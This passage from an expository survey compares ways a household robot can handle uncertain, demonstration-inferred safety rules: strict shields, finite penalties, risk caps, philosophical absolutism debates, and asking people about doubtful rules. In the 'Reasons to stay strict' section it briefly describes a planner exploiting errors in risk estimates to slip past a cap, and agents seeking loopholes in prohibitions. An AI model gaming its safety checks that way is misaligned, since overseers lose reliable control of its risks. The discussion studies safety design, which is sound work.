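| Visit W2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Visit W0 and W1, never W2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |

In the experiment, the robot trained with minimum regret always ended by visiting W2. Under the split, with all three candidates in the strict set, the robot never goes there and completes the task with probability 0.2.

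The robot trained with maximum coverage visited W0 and W1, as it would have under the split. But it stayed away from W2 only because two formulas outnumber one. If the inference had produced three slightly different versions of the last candidate, with the same total probability of 0.8, the robot would have gone to W2.

Despite its name, the chance-constrained criterion doesn't cap the chance of failure here. At δ = 0.1 it keeps the second and third candidates, which have a total probability of 0.95. These two conflict, so the robot follows the more probable one to W2 and breaks the true rule with probability 0.2, twice the tolerance. Lowering δ to zero brings back the first candidate but doesn't change the outcome. δ determines which formulas enter the score, but the robot may still violate any of them. Chou and colleagues' planner, by contrast, limits the probability that the plan itself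 is unsafe.

Which policy is better in Case 4 depends on how bad a violation is. Let V be the value of completing the task and L the loss from breaking a true prohibition. Visiting W2 is worth 0.8V − 0.2L on average, and the split is worth 0.2V. The split is therefore better if

> 0.2V > 0.8V − 0.2L, or L > 3V.

If completing the goal still counts after a violation, the robot can do better by visiting W0, W1 and W2. This plan is certain to complete the goal and is worth V − 0.2L, so the split is better only if L exceeds 4V. Scoring whole formulas amounts to setting L to zero, because a violation carries no penalty beyond the lost completion.

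With L at zero, a robot using minimum regret breaks a prohibition whenever the candidates it completes by doing so have more total probability than those it loses. So at the table with the vase, it makes the same choice as the split only if candidate B, which prohibits passing the vase, is more probable than candidate C, which requires the fork. With the two bottles of wine, it opens one.

The two methods also differ when an action only risks breaking a rule. Suppose the robot could also reach the fork by crossing the slippery rug, with a 5% risk of sliding past the vase. Crossing gains C's 0.2 and loses only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 from B, so a robot using minimum regret crosses, while a robot using the split stays off the rug.

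Shah and Shah leave out strict rules because people sometimes break a rule safely. The abstract of *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications* gives the example of a driver who crosses a solid centre line to get around a stopped vehicle or a cyclist. It argues that satisfying all the candidate formulas is enough for safety but not always necessary. A car that treated "never cross the line" as a strict rule would have to wait behind a broken-down van until the van was towed.

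Scoring whole formulas can also lead to the opposite mistake on the same road. Suppose the van will never move. One candidate, with probability 0.99, requires the car to reach its destination without ever crossing the line. The other, with probability 0.01, also requires the car to arrive but allows it to cross when the opposite lane is clear. Waiting satisfies neither candidate, because the car never arrives. Crossing when the lane is clear satisfies the second, so it scores −0.98 instead of −1, and the car crosses even though crossing is forbidden with probability 0.99. The first candidate's prohibition doesn't affect the choice because the car can't reach the destination without crossing. A prohibition also stops affecting the choice once the robot has broken another part of the same candidate, because breaking the prohibition too doesn't lower the score further.

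A car trained on the compiled automaton would instead wait on this road, because the automaton gives an unsettled run 0 rather than −1. So whether the car obeys a nearly certain prohibition depends on how the designer scores an unfinished task, whereas a shield enforces the prohibition even when the goal can no longer be reached.

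## When is strict enforcement worth the tasks it costs?

A shield enforces a prohibition equally strictly whether it is almost certainly real or almost certainly imaginary. The robot at the table with the vase would leave the fork in the drawer even if the vase rule had only a one in ten thousand chance of being real. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm a violation would do, how much the task is worth, and what the robot can achieve without the action that might break the rule.

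### The break-even probability

Suppose one action completes a task worth V, and p is the probability that a real rule forbids the action. If the rule is real, the violation costs L, and the completed task is worth nothing because the robot did it in an unacceptable way. Doing nothing is worth 0. The action is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, so the robot should act if

> p < V / (V + L).

| Cost of a violation (L) | Act if p is below |
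|---|---|
| V | 50% |
| 10V | 9.1% |
| 100V | 0.99% |
| 1,000V | 0.1% |
| 10,000V | 0.01% |

(If the completed task keeps its value despite the violation, the threshold is V/L, which is nearly the same when L is large.)

The split blocks the action at any p above zero, which amounts to an unlimited L. If a designer keeps a candidate rule with probability 0.0001 in the strict set even though it blocks the whole task, they are treating a violation as at least 9,999 times as bad as completing the task is good. That may be reasonable for a rule about fire but is hard to defend for a rule about forks and spoons.

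The threshold is lower if the robot can do something useful without the doubtful action. If the best permitted alternative is worth a share f of V, the robot should act only if

> p < (1 − f)V / (V + L).

With f = 0.8 and L = 100V, this is about 0.2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes an example of such an alternative. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with a drug that will very likely relieve it but not cure it completely. Of two other drugs, one would cure the complaint and the other would kill the patient, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The partial remedy is the sensible choice, although the doctor knows that one of the other drugs would work better.

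The same comparison works for whole policies. Let C(π) be the expected completion of a policy π, and q(π) the probability that it breaks the true safety part. If every candidate is in the strict set, the split is better than π when

> L · q(π) > V · (C(π) − C(split)).

In the version of the vase example where B has probability 0.1 and C has 0.4, fetching the fork raises the expected completion from 0.6 to 0.9 and breaks a real rule with probability 0.1. Strict enforcement is therefore worthwhile if L is more than 3V.

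### Improbable rules add up

Discarding improbable candidates is a mistake when many of them forbid the same action. Suppose L = 100V and a designer discards every candidate whose probability is below 1%. Suppose also that fifty candidates, each with a probability of 0.1%, forbid passing the vase and differ only in how they order the cutlery. At most one candidate is the true rule, so the probability that it is one of these fifty is 5%. With all fifty discarded, the robot would pass the vase, at an average value of 0.95V − 0.05 × 100V = −4.05V.

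The mistake is even worse with the twenty bottles of wine, each of which has a 5% probability of being the reserved one. If the designer discards every candidate below 10%, nothing stops the robot from opening all twenty bottles, which is certain to break the true rule.

Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes the same trap for people who ignore very small risks. Someone wants to give a friend a painkiller from an enormous pile that contains one poisoned pill, and the risk of picking that pill is just small enough to ignore. If the pile instead contains ten poisoned pills, the risk of picking any particular one is still small enough to ignore, but the risk of poisoning the friend is ten times higher and too high to ignore. The decision shouldn't depend on whether these are counted as ten outcomes or one, and it doesn't in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

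An inference program also divides up probability in a somewhat arbitrary way. If a designer adds an irrelevant fact to the template, one candidate may become two, with and without a clause about that fact, and each gets part of the original probability. So the designer should first add up the probabilities of all the candidates that a policy would break, and only then compare the total with the threshold:

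> q(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Pr(π breaks Sᵢ).

The split also has a hidden threshold for how improbable a rule can be before the robot may ignore it. In practice, the number of samples sets this threshold, because the split enforces only the candidates on the list. If Shah and colleagues' 10,000 samples were independent, a formula with probability 1/10,000 would have a 63% chance of appearing on the list, and one with probability 1/100,000 would have a chance of about 10%. A longer run would find more formulas, so the robot would have to obey more prohibitions even though the evidence was the same.

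### Three ways to relax the split

Suppose a robot has to bring dessert from the kitchen to the table and can go through either the hallway or the study. Let d mean that the dessert is on the table, h that the robot is in the hallway, s that it is in the study, and m that it is touching the piano. Neither route requires it to touch the piano.

| Candidate | Probability | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | F d |
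| B | 0.05 | F d ∧ G ¬h |
| C | 0.04 | F d ∧ G ¬s |
| D | 0.04 | F d ∧ G ¬s ∧ G ¬m |

With every candidate in the strict set, both routes are closed and nobody gets dessert. A designer could relax this in three ways:

- Enforce only the most probable candidates, adding them in order until their total probability is at least 1 − δ.
- Cap the total risk at q(π) ≤ δ and let the planner choose which candidates to risk breaking, as Chou and colleagues do for obstacles.
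- Subtract a finite penalty L for a violation.

| Method | Route | Expected completion | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable candidates, δ = 0.05 (A, B and C) | none | 0 | 0 |
| Most probable candidates, δ = 0.1 (A and B) | study | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Cap, δ = 0.05 or 0.1 | hallway | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Penalty below 19V | hallway | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Penalty above 19V | none | 0 | 0 |

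At δ = 0.1, enforcing the most probable candidates sends the robot through the study, although people are more likely to object to it entering the study than the hallway. The prohibition on the study has a total probability of 0.08, but this is split between two candidates, each less probable than B. The cap avoids this error because it depends only on the total probability.

The cap on the probability of unsafe behaviour has to apply to the whole run. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) defines a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if its probability of staying in the safe states for an entire run is at least 1 − δ. The paper contrasts this with the more common practice of limiting the average amount of unsafe behaviour. In runs of 100 steps, a limit of 5% unsafe steps on average lets a robot spend five steps in a forbidden place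 on every run.

A designer can get a whole-run guarantee from such an average by making the limit much stricter. If runs last 100 steps, keeping the average share of unsafe steps at or below 0.05% ensures that at most 5% of runs contain a violation. But this limit also rules out acceptable policies. A robot that enters a forbidden place in 5% of its runs and stays for ten steps each time meets the 5% requirement, but its average share of unsafe steps is 0.5%, ten times the limit.

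Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, also maximise reward under a cap on the chance of any violation during a run. They warn that adding up separate error bounds for every step can be overly conservative. This problem is extreme when the doubt is about whether a rule is real. If the vase rule is real with probability 1%, a robot that spends fifty steps near the vase has a 1% chance of breaking a real rule, but adding up the risk at each step would give 50%.

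Chen and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is not guaranteed to give the same solution as a cap. For example, suppose a robot has three plans.

| Plan | Value | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.4V | 5% |
| Bold | V | 10% |

With a 5% cap on risk, the robot chooses the cautious plan, but no penalty would lead it to do so. The cautious plan beats doing nothing only if the penalty is below 8V, and it beats the bold plan only if the penalty is above 12V. If the robot may choose at random, however, it can meet the cap by tossing a coin between the bold plan and doing nothing. This has a value of 0.5V and an overall risk of 5%, so it beats the cautious plan. But whenever the robot ends up following the bold plan, it takes a 10% risk, twice what the designer meant to allow.

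A cap also doesn't account for how much the robot gains by taking a risk. With a cap of 5%, it may take a 4% risk of breaking a serious rule just to fetch a toothpick. A penalty would discourage that, but it sets no upper limit on risk, so a valuable enough task can justify a 90% risk. To avoid both problems, a designer can combine a cap with a penalty.

### When the robot repeats its mistake

Suppose the robot passes the vase on 100 evenings, and there is a 1% chance that the vase rule is real. The result differs from taking a separate 1% risk each evening.

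| | New risk every evening | Same belief every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one violation | 63% | 1% |
| Expected number of violations | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of violations, if there are any | 1.6 | 100 |

If every violation does the same harm, the expected loss and the break-even probability are the same whether or not the robot reuses its beliefs. But when it reuses a mistaken belief, the violations all occur together, which is worse if a hundred violations do more than a hundred times the harm of one, for example because the household stops trusting the robot. A thousand robots that share one list of candidate rules face the same kind of risk in a single evening.

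It is much better if somebody notices the first violation and corrects the robot. It then breaks the rule at most once, while it still gets the benefit every evening if there is no such rule. Over n evenings, the threshold becomes

> p < nV / (nV + L).

With n = 100 and L = 100V, the threshold rises from about 1% to 50%. The higher threshold is justified only if people notice violations. A guest may see a robot knock over a vase, but the robot could read a private letter without anyone noticing.

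A cap on the chance of ever breaking a real rule doesn't count repetitions, so once the robot has passed the vase, passing it again doesn't count against the cap. But risks from different candidate rules do add up from task to task, so a designer who uses a cap has to keep one running total for all tasks. If repeated violations matter, the designer also needs a penalty.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

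Moral philosophers have long disagreed about a similar choice. Absolutists hold that some kinds of action are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what such a view requires of someone who isn't sure whether an action is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose an absolutist would allow the shooting if he is setting off the avalanche on purpose and forbid it if he isn't, and nobody knows which is true.

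In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that absolutists have three answers, none of which works. One is to forbid any action that might be of the forbidden kind, but this forbids almost everything, since nearly any action might break some forgotten promise. Another is to forbid only actions certain to be of that kind, but then the prohibition almost never applies.

A strict rule could instead forbid an action only if its risk is above some threshold. Huemer objects, as he says Jackson and Smith also do, that two actions can then be permissible separately but impermissible together. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers on separate slopes each have a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both is forbidden because it carries a 7.8% risk of killing an innocent person.

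An absolutist could apply the threshold to whole sequences of actions. Huemer replies that this would prohibit almost any criminal court system. Even if each conviction carried only a thousandth of the tolerated risk, some innocent person would almost certainly be punished over millions of trials.

Limiting the risk to each individual fails too. In another of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random. A limit of 10% per person would forbid shooting the man but allow destroying a city. This is the same mistake as discarding the twenty rules about wine bottles one by one.

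Huemer's own solution gives every moral reason a finite weight W. If a reason applies with probability p, its weight is p × W. This is the finite penalty, and it leads to the break-even threshold.

These arguments don't all apply equally to the split. The absolutist knows the rule but is unsure of the facts, whereas the robot would certainly pass the vase, but there may be no rule against it. The arithmetic is the same, because in both cases p is the probability that the action is wrong. But absolutists claim that no benefit can justify killing an innocent person, and that claim doesn't extend to a rule inferred from thirty table settings, even if the rule turns out to be real. So absolutism, even if correct, doesn't justify enforcing every candidate strictly.

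The objection that zero tolerance forbids everything is weaker against the split between strict safety rules and expected goals than against the absolutist's position. The split prohibits only a finite list of things, and a robot can often finish at least part of its task without doing any of them. The objection would apply in full if the robot had to obey every rule that people might have.

An infinite L also makes small risks count the same as large ones when every option carries some risk. Martin Smith considers a doctor who has to choose among three drugs that would cure a fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another 1%, and the third a minute chance. If a death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so any of them is permissible under the theory. Likewise, for the train in the tunnel, breaking a rule with probability 1% would count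 as no better than breaking one with probability 99%.

The standard repair is for an agent to minimise the chance of a violation first, and consider other benefits only to break ties. The doctor then gives the safest drug, and the train breaks the less probable rule. But even the smallest difference in risk still outweighs the whole task. Martin Smith therefore allows agents to ignore sufficiently small risks, and tries to avoid the problem with the pills by judging how abnormal an outcome would be as well as how probable. A robot's posterior gives only probabilities, so a designer using this method would have to find out separately how abnormal each rule would be.

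Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, instead proposes that the agent add up the expected violations and round the total to the nearest multiple of some number. The agent then uses ordinary value to choose between options with the same rounded total. With steps of 2%, a risk of 0.8% rounds to zero, so the robot may act. Risks of 3.2% and 4.8% both round to 4%, so a robot that must take one of them may choose the one that achieves more. The agent rounds only after adding, so fifty candidates with a probability of 0.1% each add up to 5% and don't round to zero.

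Barrington suggests using smaller steps once an agent has taken some risk, to keep it from splitting one large risk into many small ones. Huemer's courts would then need stricter and stricter standards of proof, which he considers unacceptable. A robot that keeps risking violations of new rules would similarly have to become more cautious over time.

Rounding has another odd consequence, which Barrington accepts. In his example, a man points a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at a woman. If the loaded chamber is up, firing would kill her, but not firing would let many other people die. If an empty chamber is up, firing would only frighten her. The 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so the man ought to pull the trigger. But if he knew which chamber was up, he ought not to pull it, whether the chamber was loaded or empty.

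Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism more directly, by arguing that orthodox expected utility theory can answer the critics. There is room for this because, as Martin Smith's argument makes clear, absolutists need an infinite loss only if every minor benefit adds the same amount. If the total value of all minor benefits can never exceed some ceiling B, a finite loss L larger than B outweighs any number of them. A risk p outweighs all of them too if

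> p · L > B.

Suppose that all the tables a robot could ever lay are worth at most 50V together, and that a violation costs 5,000V. No number of completed tasks then justifies a risk above 1%, although smaller risks may be worth taking. This would give a designer a reason to enforce some rules without exception, but not the improbable ones. (The debate continues in Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) and in Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn's *Absolutism and its Limits* (2024), which asks how to compare a risk to someone's life with minor ailments.)

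### Reasons to stay strict anyway

The philosophical arguments favour a finite penalty, but to set one a designer needs good estimates of L and p.

L is often unknown, and using a typical value can be badly misleading. Suppose a violation usually causes a loss of V but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000V. The average loss is about 101V, so the robot should act only if p is below about 1%. A designer who used the typical loss would set the threshold at 50%. If nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be, a strict prohibition may be the safest approximation.

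Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. With L = 100V, an action that breaks a real rule with probability 0.5% is worth 0.495V on average. If the true figure is 5%, the same action loses 4.05V on average. If these are the only two possibilities, acting is worthwhile only if the designer is at least 89% sure of the lower figure. Estimates can also be too high, and the robot then gives up tasks because it mistakes habits for rules.

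Barrington gives a reason not to trust an agent that proposes an exception. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that people want this. The argument also works for less extreme cases. Suppose breaking a rule is justified on one occasion in a thousand, and the agent recognises every such occasion but also wrongly sees a justification on one in fifty of the others. About 95% of the exceptions it proposes are then mistakes.

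This argument depends on the rule probably being real. If a rule has a 99% chance of not existing, an agent is usually right to ignore it. The argument therefore supports strictly enforcing well-established rules, but gives little support to enforcing the least probable candidates on the list.

A planner can also exploit errors in the risk estimates. Suppose there are 100 ways to do a task, each with a true risk of 5%, and each estimate has a 2% chance of being so low that it falls below a 1% cap. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one plan passes, and the planner will choose a passing plan because the others are blocked. A cap is more vulnerable to this than a fixed strict set because it lets the planner choose which rules to risk breaking.

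Barrington suggests separating a "maximiser", which proposes actions, from a "vetoer", which rejects unacceptable risks. The vetoer considers only the risk, so a larger promised benefit can't get an action approved. A shield has the same advantage. However, Barrington expects such systems to look for loopholes, so the prohibitions have to be precise.

Strict rules are also easier to check. Anyone with a recording can see whether the robot passed the vase. To judge whether the robot was right to take a 3% risk, an auditor would need to know the candidates, their probabilities and the value of the task, and the outcome would be weak evidence. Barrington illustrates this with a headache pill that has a 50% chance of killing the patient. To train an agent not to prescribe it, the trainer has to punish the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. If the set of strict rules is fixed,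 the household can also read it in advance and cross out the rules that nobody intended.

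## Should the agent ask about a doubtful rule instead of obeying it?

A household could remove false rules from the strict list, but only if somebody reads it. Otherwise, strict enforcement can keep a false rule in force for years, because a robot that never passes the vase can't learn from people's reactions that nobody minds.

Some learners even become more confident in the mistake. Suppose the robot treats every dinner that the household accepts as another demonstration. Candidates A and B differ only in B's ban on passing the vase, so both fit a dinner at which the robot avoided the vase. If the learner counts clauses, as Shah and colleagues' method does, each such dinner doubles the odds of B over A. The odds start at 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6 to one, and reach about 600 to one after ten dinners, although the household has only watched the robot act on its own guess.

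Complaints don't reliably correct this. If somebody asks where the fork is, the robot can conclude that C is the true rule, because the dinner satisfied both A and B. But if the list also included a rule that requires the fork and forbids passing the vase, the robot would learn from the complaint that people want a fork, without learning whether it may pass the vase to fetch it.

The robot could ask about a doubtful rule and keep obeying it until somebody answers, so it only has to decide whether the answer is worth the interruption.

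### What one question is worth

At the table with the vase, the split completes the task with probability 0.8. Suppose the robot first asks whether it may pass the vase and always gets a correct answer.

| Answer | Probability | What the robot then does | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 (A or C is true) | Plate, bowl, fork | 1 |
| No | 0.3 (B is true) | Plate, bowl | 1 |

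The expected completion rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the chance of a violation stays at 0. In general, if C is the expected completion without the question and C(r) the expected completion after answer r, the question is worth

> V · (Σᵣ Pr(r) · C(r) − C),

where V is again the value of completing the task. Here that is 0.2V, so the robot should ask if the interruption costs the household less than a fifth of the task's value. If the same rule applies to a hundred dinners and nothing else would have corrected the robot, one answer is worth up to 20V.

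A question is worth more when the doubtful rules block more of the task. If one of twenty bottles of wine is reserved and the robot doesn't know which, a robot following the split opens none. If it asks whether it may open a particular bottle, "yes" lets it open that one, and "no" means it can open any of the others. The guests get their wine either way, so the question is worth the full V.

An agent willing to take risks gains less from asking. In the version of the vase example where B has probability 0.1 and C has 0.4, the question is worth 0.4V under the split. A robot that instead subtracts a penalty of V for a violation would fetch the fork without asking, for an average value of 0.9V − 0.1V = 0.8V, so the answer would add only 0.2V.

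The robot could also ask whether people want a fork. Only C requires one, so the answer would distinguish C from B just as well. But the robot would have to rely on its list to infer that it may pass the vase, and the list may be incomplete. Direct permission to pass the vase doesn't depend on the list.

### Choosing what to ask

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a similarly strict agent. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is shut, into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about. It treats changes to the unknown features as forbidden until a person permits them. A designer could handle a temporal rule the same way by adding a feature, such as "the bowl went down before the plate", that changes when the agent breaks the rule.

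Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the person's patience, so the agent first works out which answers could matter. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the other side of an office. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. If that isn't allowed, the next best route involves moving a box and opening a door. The algorithm repeatedly forbids features that the best plans use and plans again, until no new features turn up. It leaves out another box and another door because the robot wouldn't touch them whatever the answers were.

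The agent may then ask once, about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best plan open to the agent after asking about the features in q, if c is the set of features it may really change. The agent picks the q with the smallest

> maximum, over all other questions q′ and all possible c, of u(q′, c) − u(q, c).

Suppose a robot can ask permission either to cross the rug, which would save it eight minutes, or to open the study door, which would save five. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that only the door is permitted, and it misses a saving of five minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the rug is permitted, and it misses a saving of eight. Under minimax regret, it should therefore ask about the rug. But if people would permit the rug with probability 0.1 and the door with probability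 0.9, asking about the rug saves 0.8 minutes on average and asking about the door saves 4.5. A robot with a trustworthy posterior should use these averages and ask about the door.

The researchers tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. The robot could always reach the switch without stepping on a carpet, but crossing carpets lowered the total penalty for the trip. Like an exhaustive search, the algorithm found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, but it needed much less computation as k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. A simpler greedy method did well when k was small. The new method had its largest advantage when k was four and all ten carpets were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions worked well.

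An agent that can't finish its task while obeying the candidate rules has no safe plan to improve. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), such an agent asks questions one at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It knows the probability that each feature is permitted and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

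Their worked example has two routes with one feature in common. In household terms, both routes cross the rug, but one also goes through the study and the other through the nursery. People permit the rug with probability 0.5 and each room with probability 0.6. It's tempting to start with a room, since a "yes" is more likely there, but the robot then needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the rug, a "no" closes both routes at once. After a "yes" it asks about one room and, if necessary, the other, so the average is

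> 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.

Finding the best series of questions exactly takes too long in larger problems, so the researchers use a score. They list the routes and also the minimal conflicting sets, which here are the smallest groups of refusals that would close every route. These sets are the rug alone, and the two rooms together. The robot has a safe plan once it has a "yes" in every conflicting set, and it has proved that there is none once it has a "no" on every route. Each feature f therefore scores

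> Pr(yes) × (share of conflicting sets containing f) + Pr(no) × (share of routes containing f).

The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each room scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the rug. This score doesn't always lead to the fewest questions. If people permit the rug with probability 0.9 and each room with probability 0.1, the robot still asks about the rug first and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a more elaborate score that estimates how many questions remain, it asks about a room first and needs 2.09.

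Both scores needed nearly as few questions as the exact method in 200 trials per setting on a 6-by-6 grid with walls and 10 to 14 carpets. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to choose each question. It was too slow to run on a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, where the elaborate score came closest to an imaginary questioner who already knew the answers.

Both papers assume that the answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others, which is rarely true of candidate rules inferred from the same demonstrations. In the wine example, a "no" about one bottle clears the other nineteen, but a method that assumed independence would still ask about a second. Asking about individual changes instead of whole formulas is a good choice here, though. If fifty candidates forbid passing the vase and differ only in how they order the cutlery, the agent needs permission to pass the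 vase only once and doesn't have to ask about each formula.

### Acting out the question

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot performs a run and asks the teacher whether it was acceptable. To choose the run, the robot adds up the probabilities of the candidate rules that each possible ending satisfies, and picks the ending whose total is closest to 0.5. It then changes the rewards to 1 for that ending, 0 for the steps on the way there and −1 for anything else, and plans with them.

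The paper's example is again the pair of candidates, one of which requires the plate before the bowl and has probability 0.3. A run with the plate first satisfies both, so the teacher's approval wouldn't show which is correct. The robot therefore puts down the bowl without the plate, which the teacher should accept with probability 0.7.

The researchers compared this method with random actions and with further demonstrations. In simulation, the learner began with two demonstrations and then received one to six more runs, with 200 trials for each number. The learner's beliefs ended up closest to the true rule when it chose its own questions. Further demonstrations made it about equally confident but less accurate. The paper suggests that repeated, identical demonstrations had led it to infer unnecessary constraints.

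Twenty-seven people then taught a real robot to lay a table, each giving two demonstrations and answering three questions. In one task, the order of three pieces mattered. In the other, the fork and the knife were optional and the small plate was forbidden. The robot laid the table correctly in all three test runs for every participant, but the true formula was the most probable candidate for only 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task and two of the six who taught the second. The test runs couldn't reveal false prohibitions, because a robot that obeys too many rules still lays an acceptable table.

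A robot following the split couldn't ask most of these questions. Putting down the bowl first has a 0.3 probability of breaking a real order rule, and the constraint covers every run, including runs meant as questions. The conflict is worse in the vase example. The method considers only runs that end with every candidate settled, and C isn't settled until the fork is on the table, so every run it could choose goes past the vase.

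A designer could limit the robot to asking about runs that obey all the enforced rules. But an accepted run rules out only the prohibitions it breaks, and these runs would break none of the enforced ones, so the robot would learn only which goals matter from the teacher's verdicts.

Some rules don't need this much protection. A bowl placed too early did no harm in the study, and the participants knew that the robot was still learning. During lessons, a designer could reasonably suspend rules about the order of dishes. But it would be reckless to let a robot run the microwave with metal inside to learn whether a person would object.

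### Asking without acting

The robot can also describe or simulate the doubtful run. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use a learned model of the environment to generate hypothetical runs, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program selects runs whose labels are uncertain, runs predicted to be very good or very bad, and runs unlike those already shown. It also favours realistic runs, because the person might not understand unrealistic ones.

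In a navigation task with simulated users, the program learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent trained on its labels never entered one. The comparison methods didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But the method isn't safe from the start, because Reddy and colleagues trained the model of the environment on random behaviour, which could break a rule before anyone has labelled anything. They mention safe demonstrations by experts as an alternative.

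To ask about a temporal rule, an agent may need only a written list of events, called a trace. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the traces labeled so far. Their program finds a trace that satisfies one of these formulas but not another, and asks a person whether the trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. The trace "pick up, pick up, deliver" violates this rule but satisfies one that only requires a delivery at some point after every pickup.

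In tests, the program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial labelled traces, it needed 6.2 more questions on average, even with as many as 5.1 million candidates. When the traces had to be possible in a particular environment, it needed 2.5 on average, because it no longer had to distinguish between formulas that differ only on impossible traces.

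To test the vase rule, a robot could describe a dinner at which it does everything right but passes the vase on the way to the fork, and ask whether that is acceptable. Asking puts nothing at risk, so it is compatible with treating safety rules strictly and goals by expectation. But the teacher in Roy and Huang's tests was a program that always answered correctly, and people may find a list of events harder to judge than a dinner table they can see.

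### Shields that loosen with knowledge

Some shields become less strict without anybody's permission. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* describes a train that has to stop before a certain point but doesn't know exactly how well its brakes work. The shield assumes the worst braking rate consistent with the measurements so far. At speed v, the train must leave a distance of

> v² / (2 × the guaranteed braking rate).

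At 20 metres per second, a train with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 m/s² needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8 m/s², it needs 250 metres, and the shield lets it brake later.

The measurements are noisy, so a new estimate may be wrong. The designer sets a total probability of failure, called the safety budget, and each statistical update uses up part of it. The shield skips an update if too little of the budget is left for it. The shield must fix how it will combine the measurements before receiving them, because otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones.

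The researchers compared agents with an adaptive shield, a fixed shield and no shield. The table gives the average reward after training for three of their tasks.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Average crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

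No agent with a shield crashed, and the adaptive shields recovered much or all of the reward lost to the fixed ones.

But these shields deal with uncertainty about the environment, not about the rule. The paper keeps the safety condition fixed as the agent learns more. The river task comes closest to an uncertain rule, because the robot doesn't know where the bridge is, so it can't tell which places are forbidden. But it knows that it must stay out of the water, and it can find the bridge by switching on its lamp and walking along the bank. Sensors can resolve that kind of doubt, as they did for the drones of Chou and colleagues, but they can't detect whether people mind if a robot passes a vase.

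A person's answer could replace the measurement. The shield would drop a prohibition once the person gave permission, just as the train's shield relaxes after a good braking test. Dropping a prohibition never shrinks the winning region, so the robot can do it mid-task without getting trapped. The safety budget would have to cover the chance that the answer is wrong.

### When answers are wrong, costly or late

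Suppose people give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After a "yes" about the vase, candidate B still has probability

> (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.022.

If the strict set contains every candidate with a probability above zero, the robot is still not allowed to pass the vase. Asking again doesn't help, because each "yes" lowers B's probability but never brings it to zero. The designer has to either count an answer as permission or remove B from the strict set once its probability is low enough.

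If the robot acts on the first answer, it completes the task with probability 0.975 and breaks a real rule with probability 0.015. The completion probability is still much higher than 0.8, but the 0.015 counts toward the bound on violations. A bound of 5% would allow three such questions.

If the learner treats answers as certain, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true rule. Roy and Huang's program, for example, discards every formula that disagrees with a label. It also accepts hints such as "something required is missing". A wrong hint only adds questions if the program uses it to choose which formulas to compare first, but it can exclude the true formula if the program uses it to narrow the search.

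An honest answer can also mislead the robot. A guest who says that passing the vase is fine may not know that the owner objects, and the owner's answer may apply only to this evening. If two culinary experts disagree about the order of the dishes, the answer depends on which one the robot asks.

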